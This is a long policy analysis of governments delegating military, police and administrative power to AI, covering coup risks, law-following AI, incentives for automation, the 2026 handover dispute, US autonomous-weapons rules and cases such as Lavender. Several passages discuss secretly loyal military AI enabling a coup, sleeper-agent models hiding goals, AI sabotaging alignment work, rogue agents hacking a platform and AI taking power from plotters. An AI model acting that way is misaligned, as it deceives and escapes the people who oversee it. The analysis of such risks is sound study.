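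Developers may be able to build openly loyal systems without anyone breaking a rule. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country threatened by a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The head of state argues that the commander-in-chief's orders should come first. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. Davidson said in the interview that programming military robots to obey the president might be entirely legal under current American law.

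Alignment research alone does little to prevent a coup, since perfectly obedient machines would obey plotters too. A coup is still possible with misaligned AI, because a plotter who didn't notice the misalignment might seize power with the AI's help and then lose it to the AI.

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that no single person can remove all of them and that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. Leaders who do not know which of them will end up with the best AI also have reason to support rules that bind everyone. That reason is strongest now and weakens as one country or company pulls ahead. Several of the safeguards also depend on how the government buys its systems, and in many countries the executive they are meant to restrain makes that decision.

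Davidson estimated that a coup could succeed if only 10% of military systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designing machines to do nothing when their orders are unclear, which sounds safe, would in that case let the plotters win.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

AI that obeys the law before its owner would do more than any other safeguard to replace a soldier's conscience. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. Because current models can read ordinary legal language, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents follow a broad set of existing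 laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They also propose that the law place duties directly on the agents.

Some orders are easy to judge under this scheme. A police system should refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd or to arrest all the opposition's candidates the night before an election. Suppose instead that the interior minister issues an emergency decree closing the capital's main square, where the opposition has planned a rally. The decree may be unconstitutional, but no court has considered it and the rally starts in two hours, so somebody has to interpret the law for the machines.

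Suppose a minister issues a decree ordering police machines to clear a square, and someone must decide whether the decree is lawful. If her own lawyers decide, she can get whatever answer she wants. A court would be more independent, but the machines will clear the square before the judge rules unless they treat a new decree as invalid until a judge approves it. If the police system relied on its own reading of the constitution, the company that trained it would have more influence over public order than most judges. Some of ten thousand human officers might refuse to enforce the decree, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused orders, but copies of one model would probably all reach the same conclusion. If they correctly judged the decree unlawful, the minister could not clear the square at all, and if they wrongly judged it lawful, nobody would stop her.

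A workable compromise might be for the machines to refuse plainly illegal orders, carry out doubtful ones only where a court can still reverse the effects, and report them immediately to a body outside the ministry. This would protect much better than blind obedience, but probably better against a sudden coup than a slow one. In the interview, Davidson said an elected leader can fill the courts and legislature with supporters and change the laws to concentrate power. He thought Venezuela was the clearest case, and mentioned Hungary as a recent example of democratic decline. Once loyal judges had upheld a law against the opposition, machine police that follow the law would enforce it.

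### How aligned AI would have to be

Davidson and Greenblatt both consider what would happen if AI were aligned, but the two sides of the debate mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit told Davidson that he meant roughly a system that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wishes without doing anything egregious. He thinks humans could still gradually lose power to such systems, and not just to a few other humans. Davidson replied that if AI were that well aligned, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Kulveit agreed only for a far more demanding kind of alignment, such as AI that does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

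Greenblatt's argument also depends on an adviser loyal to one minister. Kulveit's impression was that current models are not aligned to individual people, and that nobody was seriously trying to make them so. Forethought points out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. The researchers trained the models to do this, so the work shows that hidden goals are possible but not that they are common.

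Even a model that gives good advice might not act on it. Suppose the interior minister's AI adviser correctly tells her that breaking into an opposition party's computers would be illegal. If a copy of the same model runs her police and is told to find out who is organising a protest, it might break in anyway because that is the quickest way to find out. Greenblatt's argument depends only on the model giving good advice, but law-following AI requires the model to act on that advice. A model might also carry out an illegal order because it mistook the order for an exercise.

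Davidson doubts that partly aligned AI will last long. He expects people to set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems are aligned well enough, each generation will help make the next one better aligned. If they are not, the work will stall, possibly because the systems sabotage it. He finds gradual disempowerment most plausible with partly aligned AI, since such systems may serve people badly without trying to seize power.

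One of the 2025 paper's co-authors replied to Davidson that a solution to alignment might exist and still go unused. If safe systems perform much worse than unsafe ones, competition will keep people from adopting the safe ones. A police force under pressure to cut crime might then buy the unsafe system, even though it knew a safer one was available.

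## Why governments would hand these functions to machines

Most delegation by governments will probably happen through small decisions about individual contracts. A police force might buy an unsafe system to bring crime down, for example, without ever deciding to give up control of policing. How far delegation goes therefore depends on what the people making these decisions stand to gain or lose.

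### Speed, cost and obedience

Suppose an officer commands the air defence of a port. Each incoming drone is in range for 60 seconds, and an operator needs 20 seconds to check that it is hostile and approve a shot, so ten operators can deal with 30 drones that arrive together. If the enemy sends 90, the officer can find twenty more operators or let the system fire unless an operator stops it. She may believe that her operators have better judgement than the machine and still choose the machine, because ten operators cannot check 90 drones before some of them hit the port.

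The pressure to remove human operators grows if the enemy has already removed its own, as in Krueger's two-team model. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told CBS in February 2026 that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first (Mills, 2026, *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*). Speed is a weaker reason away from the front line, because people have time to choose next week's bombing targets themselves. But a commander who has already bought the system for the front line will find it easy to use for that too.

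A finance ministry official is more likely to compare costs per case. The figures below are invented.

| Yearly cost | 400,000 claims | 800,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, at $50 a claim | $20 million | $40 million |
| Software, at $5 million plus $1 a claim | $5.4 million | $5.8 million |
| Saving from software | $14.6 million | $34.2 million |

Claims may well rise this much, because AI makes them easy to write. Freedman (2026) points out in *Drowning in slop* that states often make their procedures hard to use, which keeps demand down. He reproduces a chart of twelve government services around the world where applications or complaints have surged, though he accepts that AI may not be the only cause. Loosemore (2026) reports in *The end to governing in prose* that most of the dozens of British public servants he has spoken to recognise the problem. Most are adding staff or obstacles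 for applicants, and most know this won't be enough.

In August, *The Economist* proposed a more radical answer, urging the British government to "prune the mass of procedural rights" and replace the cycle of applications, decisions and appeals with AI (quoted in Farrell 2026, *The downside of robot solutionism*). Citizens who use AI to claim what they are owed therefore give the state a reason to automate its decisions.

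The savings may not last. Guillaud (2026), in *L’IA pour faire des économies dans le secteur public ?*, doubts that Britain will save the billions it hopes for, because citizens also use AI and the state may not win the resulting arms race. Farrell gives a similar example from American health insurance, where doctors use chatbots to contest refusals and one doctor expected insurers to refuse more effectively with AI. If software decides claims but people still hear appeals, the pressure moves to the tribunal, and the finance ministry will soon compare costs per appeal.

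The table also leaves out mistakes. If the software wrongly refuses an extra 2% of 400,000 claims, 8,000 people might lose $6,000 each, and the total of $48 million would appear in the ministry's accounts as a further saving.

Ministers also want obedient subordinates. The reason can be innocent, such as a welfare minister wanting a new rule applied overnight, but an interior minister who wants to detain peaceful protesters would value the same obedience. He has a reason to prefer a supplier whose system obeys unlawful orders over one whose system refuses them. Suppliers can refuse too, but *AI and Its Discontents* describes how the American government barred Anthropic from its contracts in February 2026 for refusing to allow domestic surveillance and weapons beyond human control, and how rivals quickly took its place.

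### Why officials follow the machine

Lower down, a caseworker may give up a decision that is still formally hers. Her software flags a claim as fraudulent, and she thinks it may be wrong. If she follows the software and it is wrong, she gets a small amount of blame, b, because everyone else relies on it too. If she overrules it and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, she gets a larger amount, B, because her name is on the decision. Let p be the probability, in her view, that the software is wrong. Overruling it is safer for her only if

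p > B / (B + b)

If B equals b, she overrules the software whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If B is nine times b, she has to be more than 90% sure it is wrong. A careful official who is 80% sure that a claimant is honest will then still refuse the claim if she is thinking of her own career.

Her manager can change this by treating both mistakes alike, but that is hard. An investigator can easily find a fraudulent claim that somebody approved against the software's advice, whereas an honest claimant who gives up after a refusal may never appear in any record.

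### How each step makes the next look necessary

Suppose a benefit office has 1,000 caseworkers and 8% of them leave each year. The department expects software to replace them within five years. It stops hiring, since a new caseworker takes two years to train and would soon be redundant. After five years, 659 caseworkers remain. If claims have grown by 10% a year, each caseworker has about 2.4 times as many as before. The department can no longer do without the software, even though it may be worse than expected and nobody has compared it with a fully staffed office. To return to the old workload, the department would have to hire about 950 people and wait two years for them to qualify.

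The other incentives speed this up. Overworked caseworkers have less time to disagree with the software, and those who do disagree take a risk. After a year or two, their manager sees that they accept 98% of the software's proposals and concludes that their signatures add nothing. She could equally conclude that they have stopped checking, but fixing that would cost money. Caseworkers who only sign off on proposals may also lose the ability to decide claims themselves.

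All this requires only that the people who set the hiring budget expect automation. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks the AI industry has a similar expectation about society as a whole, which he calls a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in an October lecture at Harvard that people in the industry think machines will inevitably take over the running of companies and governments, though not all of them think this is good. Ball, who published the lecture as a personal essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), rejects this view. He argues that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to have put far more people out of work. If he is right, a department that stops hiring because of such forecasts may run short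 of caseworkers before the software is ready, and then have to use it anyway.

### What holds governments back

Automation can make a government easier to sue. If hundreds of caseworkers wrongly refuse 8,000 claims for different reasons, there are 8,000 small disputes, most of them not worth a lawyer's time. If one faulty rule causes all 8,000 refusals, there may be a single lawsuit over $48 million. A ministry's lawyers therefore have good reason to demand testing before the system goes live. But claimants must first discover the faulty rule, which would be harder if the government had cut their procedural rights. European law also restricts fully automated decisions about people, as the SCHUFA case showed, though a department may try to comply by having an employee merely sign the machine's decisions.

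Legislators can withhold money or require a human decision by statute. They also have selfish reasons to keep officials in place, since they gain influence by taking up constituents' cases and making officials explain themselves in public. But automation could strengthen legislators if they write the rules that machines apply. Loosemore wants the state to use information it already holds, with people's consent, to offer them what they are due instead of waiting for a claim. This would help disabled people who never apply, but he acknowledges that it needs rules a machine can apply. A legislature that wrote those rules would settle questions it used to leave to caseworkers, but it would lose power to the department's engineers if they wrote them instead. Who writes the rules therefore probably matters more to a legislature's power than whether a machine applies them.

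Public-sector unions can strike, and they are strongest before automation begins. They are better at stopping dismissals than at protecting vacant posts, so a hiring freeze lets a department shrink without a confrontation. Senior officials may also resist, because running an office of 1,000 people brings more standing than supervising 50 people and a software contract. They can delay automation by asking for another pilot study or finding problems with the procurement. The delay is self-interested, but it gives the public time to find out what the system does. However, an ambitious deputy may see the AI programme as the quickest route to promotion.

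Officials have a better reason to wait when the systems are unreliable. In July 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson, hundreds of rogue AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. A police chief who has read about this will hesitate before giving an agent access to criminal records. But this reason will weaken as the systems become more reliable, even if nobody argues against it.

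Voters' distrust is harder to measure, because people can dislike the AI industry and still accept a machine's decision about their own benefits. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77% worried about electricity costs. Those figures are weak evidence of whether people would accept automated welfare decisions. More relevantly, Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls giving an all-powerful AI control of humanity's future "extremely unpopular" with the public, but someone who rejects that idea might still be glad to have a claim approved in a day. Pollsters would learn more by asking about one decision, such as a disability claim, and telling respondents the error rates of the caseworker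 and the machine and whether a person would hear the appeal.

Politicians have noticed the hostility anyway. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, told Axios in November that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Voters seem much more likely to stop a bill to replace judges with machines than to stop a department from leaving posts empty or a caseworker from signing without reading.

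Unions, courts and voters mostly react to visible events, such as mass dismissals or a scandal, but a government can hand work to machines through many decisions that attract no attention. These groups have the least influence over the armed forces, where much is secret and soldiers in many countries have no right to strike. A government could therefore delegate a great deal without ever persuading the public that it should.

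### The argument that some handover is right

Governments might also be persuaded to hand over these functions because machines could make fewer fatal mistakes. Suppose a country receives a million life-threatening emergency calls a year, and human dispatchers make a fatal mistake in 0.4% of them, while an AI system would do so in 0.25%. Keeping people in charge would then mean 1,500 more deaths a year, and a minister who insisted on it would owe the families a very good reason. Mills describes supporters of handover making the same argument about self-driving cars, that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer.

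Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the AI industry, would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity", provided people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned (quoted in Teslo 2026, *Handing over humanity*). Teslo objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that the AI was aligned, or how most of humanity would have consented.

Saving lives is a strong argument for handing emergency calls to machines. Even if a single system failed everywhere at once and killed 15,000 people, it would still save lives overall as long as such failures happened less than once every ten years. The argument is less clear for air defence, where a system might prevent 15 accidental deaths a year but could also shoot down the wrong aircraft and start a war that kills a million people. Such a system does more harm than good if it raises the yearly chance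 of that war by more than 15 in a million. Ruling out a risk that small from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 200,000 years without such a war. Human officers can also start a war by mistake, so the decision depends on the difference between the two risks, which nobody knows.

Saving lives is a reason to let a machine do the work, but it doesn't justify giving up the ability to take the work back. A country could let AI dispatch its ambulances and keep enough trained dispatchers to replace the AI within a day. This would cost money every year, mostly to pay the dispatchers to practise, and the finance ministry would be tempted to cut the funding.

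### The November 2026 dispute

AI companies began arguing publicly about a handover to AI in November 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a cure for cancer in return for losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". The Straits Times reported both remarks in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

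Neither man named Anthropic, but Mills did three days later in her report for Axios. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, she wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also reported that Amodei, in a February interview with *The New York Times*, had favoured turning decisions over to AI where lives or safety depend on them. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

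Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*), but had mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought greater automation would save many lives, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop, to limit job losses or to keep AI from building its successors with too little supervision. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI*), he also thought people may want to keep doing some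 things that AI does better, so that they continue to understand and control what matters.

He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Altman himself had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Castro suggests that the two sides may differ less in what they do than in what they say. Axios stood by its report.

The claim about Anthropic's employees comes from anonymous sources, and rival companies had a commercial interest in the story. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz calls Axios's framing uncharitable and finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. Williams does not believe the denial, and thinks that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest the opposite. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In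 *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), Lovely objects that nobody voted to replace people with machines, which applies equally to Anthropic's rivals. Mowshowitz thinks none of the companies has a real alternative to handover. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI.

### When completing the task is governing

Amodei's distinction fits the state's core functions less well than it fits his three examples. People largely agree on what counts as a car crash, and a drug company does not exercise power over anyone just by using AI.

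Suppose a law punishes burglary with two to six years in prison, and an AI system sentences 30,000 burglars a year. Each sentencing decision is a separate task with a clear end. But if the system makes sentences three months longer on average, it adds 7,500 years of imprisonment annually that no legislator voted for. Human judges also shape policy through individual sentences, but there are many of them and they disagree, so lawyers and newspapers can see that there is something to argue about.

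The more the law leaves open, the more a task amounts to governing. Working out the tax on an ordinary salary leaves almost nothing open, so Amodei's distinction holds there. Deciding whether someone is too ill to work leaves a lot open. So does targeting, because the law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is no formula for what counts as excessive. A weapon that chose its own targets would have to make that judgement every time. Amodei thinks democracies may need autonomous weapons, but it is hard to say which side of his distinction they would fall on.

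Legislators often choose vague words because they cannot agree on precise ones or cannot foresee every case, so it is hard for them to write rules that leave nothing open. An AI system applying a vague rule has to interpret it, and its developers' training choices will affect how it does so.

Amodei has a better defence, which is that he insists on legitimate democratic processes. A parliament that votes to let a machine sentence burglars, checks the results every year and can give the work back to judges is still governing, much as it is when it leaves sentencing to judges now. On this view, whether people can take a task back matters more than whether the task counts as governing. Taking back the sentencing of burglars requires judges who still know how to do it, and a finance ministry will question paying them while a machine does the work.

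## How much police, military and administrative power AI now holds

Governments announce AI programmes more readily than they explain what the software decides, so it is easy to overstate how much power they have handed over. In late 2026, most known AI in armies, police forces and ministries gives advice or makes recommendations that a person must approve. In a few areas, such as air defence and routine tax assessment, machines act first and people can only object, and some of those systems are decades old. Other cases are harder to classify, such as when an officer formally decides but has only twenty seconds to approve a target, or when his superiors have told him to trust an app.

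### What American rules allow

The United States has unusually detailed public rules on autonomous weapons, and they permit more than officials sometimes suggest. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US military may build and use such weapons, but their designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might do that by choosing a stretch of road and a two-hour window, then leaving the weapon to find its own targets. The weapon must keep to the time and place the commander intended, and trained operators must have a clear way to switch it off.

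The directive therefore allows decisions that nobody reviews one by one, provided senior officials have approved the weapon. Three officials must approve it before development starts, and three must approve it before it reaches the troops. Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had needed this review by 2019, and that the deputy defence secretary can waive most of it when the military need is urgent. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons went through the review, so it is hard to know how often officials have used it since 2019.

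Weapons that defend bases, ships and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack do not need the senior review, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people. The officer defending a port against 90 drones could use this exemption. The Phalanx gun, which navies have used since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. A sailor switches that mode on and can stop it, so firing is a decision with a human veto, though the sailor may have only a few seconds to use it.

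In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is true only in the loose sense that someone activates the weapon and is responsible for what it does. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

The directive also leaves out cyber operations and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so software that picks a target and passes it to a separate weapon is a borderline case. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, proposes extending the directive to any software whose choices can lead to a strike. This would probably matter more than a stricter rule for individual drones. The Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave it permanent programme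 status and made it central to its plan to connect the armed services.

In June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" meant.

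The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress because it is the Pentagon's own policy. Some senators want to change that. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the directive into its draft of the yearly defence bill and made it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of how the system selected targets. In the same draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December.

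A statute would also need people to enforce it. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request cut that office's funding by two thirds. The office would then probably check fewer weapons or check them less thoroughly, whatever the law required.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys and integrates drones for all the services, started in late 2025 with $225 million. For 2027 the administration requested about $54 billion, 240 times as much. That is only a request, and much of the money would buy drones that people fly by remote control. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone efforts together. It should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal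 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress did not act, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary".

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute escalated until the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

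The Pentagon had a reasonable case for setting the limits itself, because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but not the managers of an AI company. But "lawful" excludes less than it seems to. The directive permits fully autonomous weapons, and Congress had not defined how much human judgement they need. A supplier that accepted every lawful use therefore agreed in advance to whatever the Pentagon allowed in the next version of its own policy.

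Court rulings have been mixed. President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and in late March a judge in San Francisco blocked that order while the case continued. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's supply-chain label. According to MeriTalk, this meant that Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies, and that defence contractors could use its model, Claude, only outside their Pentagon work.

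In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic. Her 59-page ruling firmly rejected penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government was expected to appeal, and a separate label under a different law was still before the Washington court. Anthropic had not regained its military work by early September, when, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

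During the case, the president made the Pentagon's position general policy. In NSPM-11, he told national security agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the agencies depend on, prevent its use or secretly modify it. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

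This has advantages for democratic control. A company that could switch off an army's software in wartime would hold a power nobody elected it to have, and a ban on secret changes makes it harder for an insider to build in a hidden loyalty. But the memorandum may also discourage suppliers from building AI that refuses unlawful orders, one of the safeguards against coups that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. It defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective", so it might allow such refusals. A cautious company would still worry that officials would decide a model "prevents use" if it refused an order of doubtful legality, and would train the model to comply.

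### Targets in Gaza and drones in Ukraine

The best-known account of AI-recommended targets comes from a 2024 report by the Israeli magazine *+972* and its partner Local Call, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. They said that early in the war an officer spent about 20 seconds on each recommended target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

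One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. About 3,700 of the names would be mistakes. These figures are upper limits, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. It is also unclear whether the same check applied throughout the war or to senior commanders.

Israel's military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the software as a database for comparing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If that is right, Lavender was only advisory, but if the officers are right, people nearly always accepted its recommendations and the approving officer added little beyond a signature. Outsiders cannot tell from the written procedure which account is right, because a human approves the target in both.

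People fly most of the drones in Ukraine, a war that is also often cited as proof that machines now decide whom to kill. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Hitting one target with a small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine. CSIS judges that nobody has fielded a drone that handles the whole task alone, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though it says Russia has come closest with the V2U. Elsewhere in the same analysis, CSIS writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with that judgement.

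Both armies want drones with more autonomy because jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot. Suppose a pilot chooses a truck as the target, and the drone loses the signal and flies the last kilometre by itself. The pilot made the decision to attack, but he can't call the drone back if a family gets out of the truck ten seconds later.

They also lack people. Suppose a brigade has 300 drone crew and needs five for each mission, so it can fly 60 missions at once. If better software lets each person supervise five drones, the same brigade can fly 1,500. Each drone then gets a fifth of one person's attention, though the brigade could still truthfully report that a human supervises every drone.

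Delta may be Ukraine's most important software. It shows soldiers where friendly and enemy forces are, analyses live video and keeps drones out of one another's way. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map. It now connects around 400 types of drone, and CSIS thinks the force would be ungovernable without such a system. Commanders see much of the battlefield through Delta and would find it very hard to fight without it, even though it does not decide whom to attack.

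### Promises about nuclear weapons, and talks about the rest

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement, with no way to check that either side kept to it. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, did not take part.

In December 2024 Congress adopted a policy statement that AI should not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires deliberate human action. The Senate committee's 2026 draft goes further and would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang points out that the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, a restriction Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

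Presidential policy on keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions has probably become weaker. Biden's 2024 guidance on AI in national security forbade agencies to remove humans from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's new memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which seems to include that ban. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, but the classified annex it calls for might.

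These commitments barely cover the information a president receives. If early-warning software reports 40 incoming missiles, the president may have less than ten minutes to respond. The decision would legally be entirely human, but it would depend on whether the software was right and whether anyone had time to check.

Diplomats have been meeting at the UN in Geneva since 2014 to discuss other weapons, but they still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, a professional development site for the Australian Army. Australia was not among them. NATO's principles use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is closer to the American wording. The difference could matter in a case like Lavender, where a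 commander in a hurry could argue that a 20-second check was appropriate, even though it would be hard to describe as meaningful control.

The talks work by consensus, so any large military power can block a treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further discussions, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Such votes are not binding. The Geneva group was due to report to a treaty conference in November 2026. Any new protocol agreed there would bind only the states that ratified it.

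### Police and immigration officers

Directive 3000.09 applies only to the Defense Department, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. American police forces have no equivalent national rules, and their use of AI varies from city to city.

Many police forces now have software that drafts reports. Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon launched in 2024, produces a draft from the audio of an officer's camera. The officer fills in gaps, edits the text and signs it. The report can decide whether prosecutors charge someone, and months later it may be most of what the officer remembers. The original version of Draft One did not keep its first drafts, so a defence lawyer could not tell which words the software had written. California responded with a law, in force since January 2026, that requires police to disclose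 the use of AI and keep the first draft. Keeping the draft helps others check whether the officer reviewed it carefully, although the law does not ensure careful review.

Police also send drones to emergency calls. Chula Vista, a Californian city near the Mexican border, started sending them ahead of patrol cars in 2018 and had flown them to around 20,000 calls by 2025. That year, the federal aviation regulator made it much quicker for other forces to get approval for similar drone programmes. Human pilots fly or supervise the drones, and police commanders decide how to respond to the footage. In 2022, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases. People protested even though humans would have controlled the robots remotely, and the supervisors reversed the decision a week later.

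London's Metropolitan Police report that their facial recognition cameras scanned about three million faces in public places in the year to September 2025. The cameras produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten, or about one in 200, were false. Officers made 962 arrests. An alert counts as advice because an officer looks at the person and decides whether to stop them, and the officer can usually sort out a mistake on the spot. The figures do not show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

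Since 2025, American immigration officers have carried Mobile Fortify, an app that uses facial recognition to compare a photograph taken in the street with government databases. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in October 2025 that officials had told his committee they treated a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an officer could disregard a birth certificate showing that the person was American if the app's result contradicted it.

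If Thompson's account is accurate, the officer still makes the arrest, but the app has settled the main question. In the formula for the caseworker who fears blame, B is very large for an officer with such instructions, because overruling the app means disobeying a superior as well as risking a mistake. The person stopped can take the matter to a judge, but may have to do so from a detention centre.

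The same agency ordered a $30 million system called ImmigrationOS from the software company Palantir in April 2025. Its purposes include helping to choose whom to arrest first and tracking who has left the country. A ranking like this can have a large effect even if it isn't used to decide who should be deported. If officers can make 1,000 arrests a week from a list of a million people, then for nearly everyone on the list, whether they are arrested that week depends on their place in it. A judge who later hears a case will usually consider whether the person may stay, not why officers came for that person first.

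### Ministries and courts

The United Arab Emirates has made some of the boldest announcements. In 2025 its government said that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. It also set up an office to help write laws with AI, which it expected to make lawmaking 70% faster. The cabinet system is on the first step, because it advises without a vote. The drafting office may have more influence, because ministers who receive a finished text tend to argue only about the parts they notice.

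In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella, which he said would keep corruption out of public contracts. At that point Diella was an assistant on the government's website that helped people obtain documents. Rama said that decisions on contracts would move to it step by step. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician legally holds the power. That is reassuring if Diella behaves strangely, but less so if the aim was to remove politicians from decisions about contracts, because whoever sets the criteria can still favour a friend's company.

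US federal agencies other than the Defense Department listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024 and marked over 200 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Most of the rest are ordinary office work. Since 2025 the government has also bought chatbots for much of its workforce. They help officials write letters or summarise files, and officials can ignore what they produce.

AI has a more important role in a trial in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used it to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare pays for them. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and doctors can resubmit it or appeal. But the companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, so a clinician who overrules the software to approve a treatment costs her employer money.

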